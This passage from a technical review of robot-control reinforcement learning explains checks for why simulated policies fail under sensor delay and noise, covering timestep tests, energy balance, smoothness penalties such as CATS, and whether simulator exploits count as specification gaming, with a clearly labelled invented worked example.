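A mass on a spring shows what the check detects. Explicit Euler, the crudest integration method, updates position from the old velocity and velocity from the old position. If the mass oscillates at ω radians per second, each timestep of Δt seconds multiplies its energy by 1 + ω²Δt². With ω = 20 and a timestep of 10 milliseconds, the factor is 1.04, and the energy grows about fiftyfold in a second with no motor running. At 5 milliseconds it grows about sevenfold. Physics engines normally use better methods with much smaller errors, but those errors also shrink with the timestep,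 and any return that depends on them should shrink too.

Halving the timestep won't reveal errors that don't depend on it. The solver that hid the Minitaur's motor oscillation, for example, is stable at any timestep. Switching to another physics engine can reveal more errors. In *Evolution of Virtual Catapults*, Chaumont, Egli and Adami built a system for evolving simulated creatures that lets the user switch engines on the fly.

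However, a policy can do worse in a second engine because that engine adds errors of its own, so a disagreement between engines doesn't show which one is wrong. *A New Quaternion-Joint Cable-Driven Redundant Manipulator Configuration and its Control Through FABRIK* (2026) describes a cable-driven arm simulated in MJX, the version of MuJoCo that runs on graphics cards. Tight limits on cable length made the joint velocities jitter. To keep the cables stiff, the developers generated the target poses with the CPU version and removed joint velocities from the critic's input.

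An energy balance gives more direct evidence. The experimenter calculates the work done by the motors (torque times joint speed, summed over time) and compares it with the change in the body's mechanical energy, including energy stored in any springs. On a fixed floor with no outside pushes, the body cannot gain more energy than the motors supply, so any excess comes from the simulator.

The next check measures how much the command changes per unit change in the observation. In *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) perturb each observation a policy visits with ten noise samples and take half the mean squared change in the command, D. For the one-variable policy u = −Kx and noise of variance V, D equals K²V/2, so K = √(2D/V). In their results for two PPO Hopper policies, raising the noise's standard deviation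 sixfold multiplied D by about 35. A constant gain would multiply it by 36, so these policies respond almost linearly over that range.

Adding noise of a realistic size is a better way to measure a policy's sensitivity than taking the derivative of the network. When a command sits at its limit, the derivative is close to zero, even though a small error in a sensor reading might flip the command to the opposite limit. The average can also hide a few very sensitive states, so an experimenter should report a high percentile of the sensitivity along with the mean. Kobayashi and Yamanaka (2026), in *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, argue that an earlier smoothing method worked poorly partly because it minimised average sensitivity and so did too little about the worst cases.

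Comparing the frequency content of the commands with and without noise shows whether fast switching comes from the noise or from the policy itself. Ahn and colleagues split the rate of change of the command into two parts, J × (rate of change of the state) and J × (rate of change of the noise), where J is the matrix of the policy's slopes. Without noise, only the first part remains. For SAC on Hopper, their high-frequency score (lower is smoother) was 1.51 with clean readings and 2.20 with mild noise, so most of the fast switching was present without noise.

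Under delay, the experimenter can also estimate the gain k from the frequency of the oscillation. At the edge of stability, the continuous loop from the first section oscillates at ω = √(k² − a²), so k = √(ω² + a²), where a is the rate at which the body falls. The experimenter can put this k into the formula for the longest stable delay and check whether the result matches the delay at which the policy collapsed.

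If an open-loop controller performs well, the delay is not too long for every controller, because a fixed schedule gives the same return at every delay. Poor performance is inconclusive, since the task may need feedback. Retraining takes the most compute of the checks. As the experiments on training under delay showed, it needs an algorithm built for delay, and a low return is evidence of too long a delay only if the simulator includes random disturbances of a realistic size.

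### An invented case

The numbers in this example are invented. A policy trained without noise or delay controls a two-legged body with 12 sensor readings and a control step of 10 milliseconds. Its nominal return is 4000. When all readings are delayed, the frozen policy's return is 3900 at 10 milliseconds, 3400 at 20 and 700 at 30. All returns are averages over ten training seeds.

| Check | Result |
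|---|---|
| Halve the physics timestep | 3940 without delay, 690 at 30 ms |
| Lock the joints and let the body tip over | Tilt grows at a rate of 5 per second |
| Delay one reading at a time by 30 ms | 1100 for the torso's turning rate, above 3500 for each of the others |
| Train without the torso's turning rate | 2300 without delay |
| Inspect the hip command at 30 ms | Swings 8 times a second |
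| Run a tuned open-loop gait | 1500 at every delay |
| Train with a smoothness penalty and no delay | 3800 without delay, 3300 at 30 ms |
| Retrain at 30 ms with a memory of commands | 3600 at 30 ms |

Halving the timestep barely changes the return, so numerical error is an unlikely cause. A simple gain can stabilize a body that tips over at a rate of 5 per second with up to 200 milliseconds of delay, far more than the 30 milliseconds here. The retrained policy reaches a return of 3600, which confirms that the delay is manageable.

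Most of the loss comes through the reading of the torso's turning rate. The policy trained without that reading scores only 2300 in the clean simulator, so the task requires it, at least for a policy without memory. If that policy had scored 3900, we would have concluded that the original policy depended on a reading it didn't need.

The remaining possible cause is the gain. Eight swings a second is ω = 50 radians per second, which with a = 5 gives k of about 50 and a longest tolerable delay of 29 milliseconds. Holding each command for a 10-millisecond control step accounts for about 5 of those milliseconds, so the loop should become unstable at an added delay of about 24 milliseconds. The policy collapsed between 20 and 30. This agreement is only rough support, because the formula describes a single variable and the body has many joints. The smoothness penalty is better evidence, because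 it restored most of the delay tolerance in a policy that had never trained with delay.

At 30 milliseconds the frozen policy loses 3300 points, and retraining recovers 2900, or 88 per cent. The remaining 400 could be an unavoidable effect of the delay or a shortfall in learning, and these checks don't separate the two. The frozen policy also scores less than half as much as the open-loop gait, so at this delay its feedback hurts performance more than it helps.

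### Why learned policies push commands to their limits

Commands that jump between extremes look like a symptom of a bad policy, but they are often the best solution to the task as the designer wrote it. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, derive this from optimal control theory. They consider a body whose state changes at the rate f(s) + g(s)a, where the command a lies between −1 and 1. The reward is r(s) − c(a), so c is the price of the command. Let b be the gain in future reward per unit of command at a given moment. The best command then maximises b·a − c(a):

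- If commands are free, the expression is a straight line in a, so its maximum is at an end of the range. The best command is 1 when b is positive and −1 when b is negative.
- If the price is |a|, the best command is 0 while b is between −1 and 1, and an extreme otherwise.
- If the price is a², the best command is b/2, cut off at ±1, so intermediate values are common.

The one-variable example had no limit on its command. With a limit of ±1 and a gain of 1.2, the command would reach the limit whenever x is more than 0.83 from zero.

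Seyde and colleagues replaced the usual Gaussian policies, which can choose any value in the range, with policies that can choose only the two extremes. Across four learning algorithms and eight tasks from the DeepMind Control suite, the restricted policies generally did about as well. The Gaussian policies also mostly used extreme commands on several tasks, including those with the walker and the four-legged body.

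Seyde and colleagues also ran one of the few frozen-policy tests that include delay. They took policies trained under ideal conditions and tested them under Gaussian noise of 0.3, a delay of 6 steps, readings that stuck or dropped out for 5 steps, and a lower control rate. The restricted and Gaussian policies kept similar shares of their return. They suggest that the body's inertia smooths the jumps. The similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Gaussian policies were often close to bang-bang.

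Inertia can't protect every actuator, as the forestry vehicle's hydraulics showed. Saturated commands are therefore a reason to check the actuator model, but they don't explain a collapse on their own.

Seyde and colleagues also added penalties for large commands and changes in command on the walker and the quadruped. The commands became smaller and smoother, but the policies were only slightly more robust, and the quadruped lost some of its original return. These results suggest that a moderate penalty does little to make a policy more robust on a simulated robot.

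### Smoothness penalties

A smoothness penalty can also go directly into the policy's training loss, without changing the reward. Ahn and colleagues use the loss

RL loss + (n/N) λ × average of ‖μ(s) − μ(s′)‖²,

where μ(s) is the command in state s, s′ is the next state, n is the number of training steps so far and N the total. The penalty's weight rises from zero to λ, so the policy first learns the task and then learns to do it smoothly. They call the method CATS.

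The penalty compares only successive states, but it may also help a policy tolerate sensor noise, which can push a reading in any direction. If two states can lead to the same next state, the penalty pulls both commands towards the command in that next state. Ahn and colleagues prove that the average squared difference between two such commands is at most twice the penalty. That this makes the policy tolerate noise is a hypothesis, which assumes that nearby states often share next states. Their measurements support the hypothesis on most tasks, though SAC on a lunar-lander task is an exception.

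The tests added uniform noise to every reading the finished policies received, up to ± half of each channel's usual spread. The table gives the return without noise, the return at the highest noise level, and the share of the noise-free return that the policy kept. CAPS is an older method that also penalises differences between commands at randomly perturbed states, and LipsNet++ limits the policy's slope in all directions.

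| Task and algorithm | No penalty | CAPS | LipsNet++ | CATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, PPO | 2658 → 1343 (51 %) | 2440 → 1500 (61 %) | 1878 → 1228 (65 %) | 3002 → 1743 (58 %) |
| Hopper, SAC | 2656 → 1114 (42 %) | 2856 → 1063 (37 %) | 2570 → 1384 (54 %) | 3046 → 1846 (61 %) |
| Walker2d, PPO | 3510 → 1652 (47 %) | 3626 → 2398 (66 %) | 2344 → 2109 (90 %) | 4071 → 2427 (60 %) |
| Walker2d, SAC | 4189 → 2902 (69 %) | 4651 → 3082 (66 %) | 4419 → 3692 (84 %) | 4714 → 3583 (76 %) |

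CATS kept a larger share than the unpenalised policy in all four rows, by 7 to 19 percentage points. LipsNet++ kept the largest share in three rows, but with PPO it reduced the clean return by about 30 per cent, much as the cautious gain did in the one-variable example. With only ten seeds, some differences are uncertain. For example, the 95 per cent intervals for CATS and plain PPO on Walker2d overlap under noise. Ahn and colleagues tuned CATS and LipsNet++ themselves but took the settings for CAPS from earlier work.

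Part of the fast switching in ordinary policies seems to serve no purpose. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) fine-tuned SAC policies to make them smoother. The score for high-frequency content fell by 15.1 per cent on average, while the Walker return fell only from 4467 to 4419.

Ahn and colleagues tested policies on a real arm, counting a success when the gripper came within 10 centimetres of a target and stayed there for one second. Plain PPO succeeded on 3 of 36 targets, CAPS on 18 and CATS on 26, although all three had succeeded every time in simulation. When the limit was 5 centimetres, CATS succeeded on only 6 of 36, so smoothness removed the violent oscillation but did not close the rest of the gap between simulation and the real arm. These policies used camera images, which add their own errors.

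Ahn and colleagues ran no delay test. A lower gain should tolerate a longer delay, and a penalty on the policy, unlike a filter on the commands, adds no lag. Kobayashi and Yamanaka report that their improved penalty gave a real four-legged robot a smoother, more energy-efficient walk that withstood sudden changes in the commanded speed, but that isn't a test of delay tolerance either. Testing finished policies, trained with and without a penalty, over a range of delays would take little compute.

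### Too little noise and too much

A policy can also rely on the noise it had in training. In *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) evolved small neural networks in simulation to make the Khepera, a small two-wheeled robot, either drive around without hitting obstacles or approach a lamp. They measured the noise of the real sensors and motors, then ran the evolution with no noise, the measured noise or twice the measured noise, five times for each task and noise level. They then ran the evolved networks on the robot and scored, out of 10, how closely its behaviour matched the simulation.

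| Noise in simulation | Match, obstacle avoidance | Match, light seeking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Twice the measured level | 6.8 | 5.4 |

The marks are subjective, and there are only five runs per cell. The individual failures are more informative. In simulation, one network evolved without noise always turned by exactly ninety degrees and circled the arena indefinitely. On the real robot, the turns were never exact, and the robot hit obstacles because the network did not use the sensors on one side.

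A light seeker evolved with double noise failed in the opposite way. When it faced the lamp squarely, the readings from its two sensors were both just below the threshold. In simulation, the extra noise occasionally pushed both over the threshold, which drove the robot forward. The real robot had less noise, so it jittered on the spot and sometimes backed into the wall.

*Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality*, a later paper, cites this experiment and an earlier one as confirming that simulated conditions should match real ones closely. A stress test of a policy trained with noise should therefore include a run with less noise than in training, because a sweep that only adds noise would have missed the light seeker's failure.

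### Whether a collapse shows specification gaming

Specification gaming is behaviour that scores well on the stated objective but doesn't do what the designer wanted. Some people would call a policy that collapses under a 20-millisecond delay an example of this. The designer wanted a robot that walks, but the score rewarded a way of moving that requires perfect sensor readings and instant motors, which no real robot has.

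The opposing view is that the policy solved the problem it was given. The gain of 1.2 is the exact optimum for the one-variable body. The simulator left out noise and delay, so on this view the mistake is in the problem statement.

The second view fits most collapses better. A high gain is ordinary good control when readings are fresh, and a robot with a fast enough loop could use it. Calling the policy an exploit is a stronger claim, which fits when part of the return disappears in a more accurate simulation that still has perfect readings and immediate commands. A drop in return after halving the timestep or an excess in the energy balance would support that claim. Saturated commands and collapse under noise or delay don't support it.

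Flying bodies meet this standard easily. In *The humanoid can fly in Pybullet*, a post on the forum for the PyBullet simulator, the user tingxfan reported that a trained humanoid had learned to fly, and another user said the same of a four-legged robot. Erwin Coumans, the forum's administrator, listed joint limits, excessive torques and too large a timestep as possible causes and advised reducing the torques and timestep. The problem dates back at least to *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994), in which Sims evolved the bodies and controllers of simulated creatures. Langdon's bibliography of genetic programming quotes his warning that simulation bugs "will inevitably be discovered and exploited". On his web page, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims calls such outtakes "unexpected methods of cheating".

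Other claims that a policy exploits its simulator rest on weaker evidence. *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024) describes a PPO gait on HalfCheetah as exploiting the MuJoCo engine, based on how the gait looks in a few video frames. The paper calls this analysis subjective. The gait also fails under deliberately harmful perturbations, but a high gain could explain that. Running the same policy with a halved timestep would test the claim directly. Seyde and colleagues write more cautiously that maximising return "may exploit" peculiarities of the simulation and the task.

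The ninety-degree turner is harder to classify. It did not rely on numerical error, since a perfectly accurate, noise-free simulator would also have let it circle forever. But the score rewarded fast, straight driving and had no term for distance from obstacles, because Jakobi and colleagues expected the cluttered arena to make avoidance necessary. The network scored well while blind on one side, so it did game the specification. Moving the obstacles in the noise-free simulator would probably have exposed it.

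### What a report must state

Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, found that the design of the simulated environment matters significantly for what a policy learns, so a reader needs those details as well as the name of the algorithm. To support a verdict on a collapse, a report should give:

- the physics timestep and the control step, with every delay in milliseconds; Menlo's *Simulation Training Environment*, for example, states 200 physics updates and 50 policy steps a second, with delays on both readings and commands,
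- where the fault enters, including which channels it affects, whether noise comes before or after normalisation, and whether a delay applies to targets or torques,
- whether the policy and its normalising statistics were frozen, and what noise and delay it had in training,
- the clean return, the return of an idle or open-loop controller, and the share of falls,
- the number of training seeds, with a separate result for each,
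- the return after retraining under the same fault, with the algorithm, its memory of past commands and its training budget,
- the clean return with a halved timestep or in another engine,
- the explanations that the checks did not rule out.
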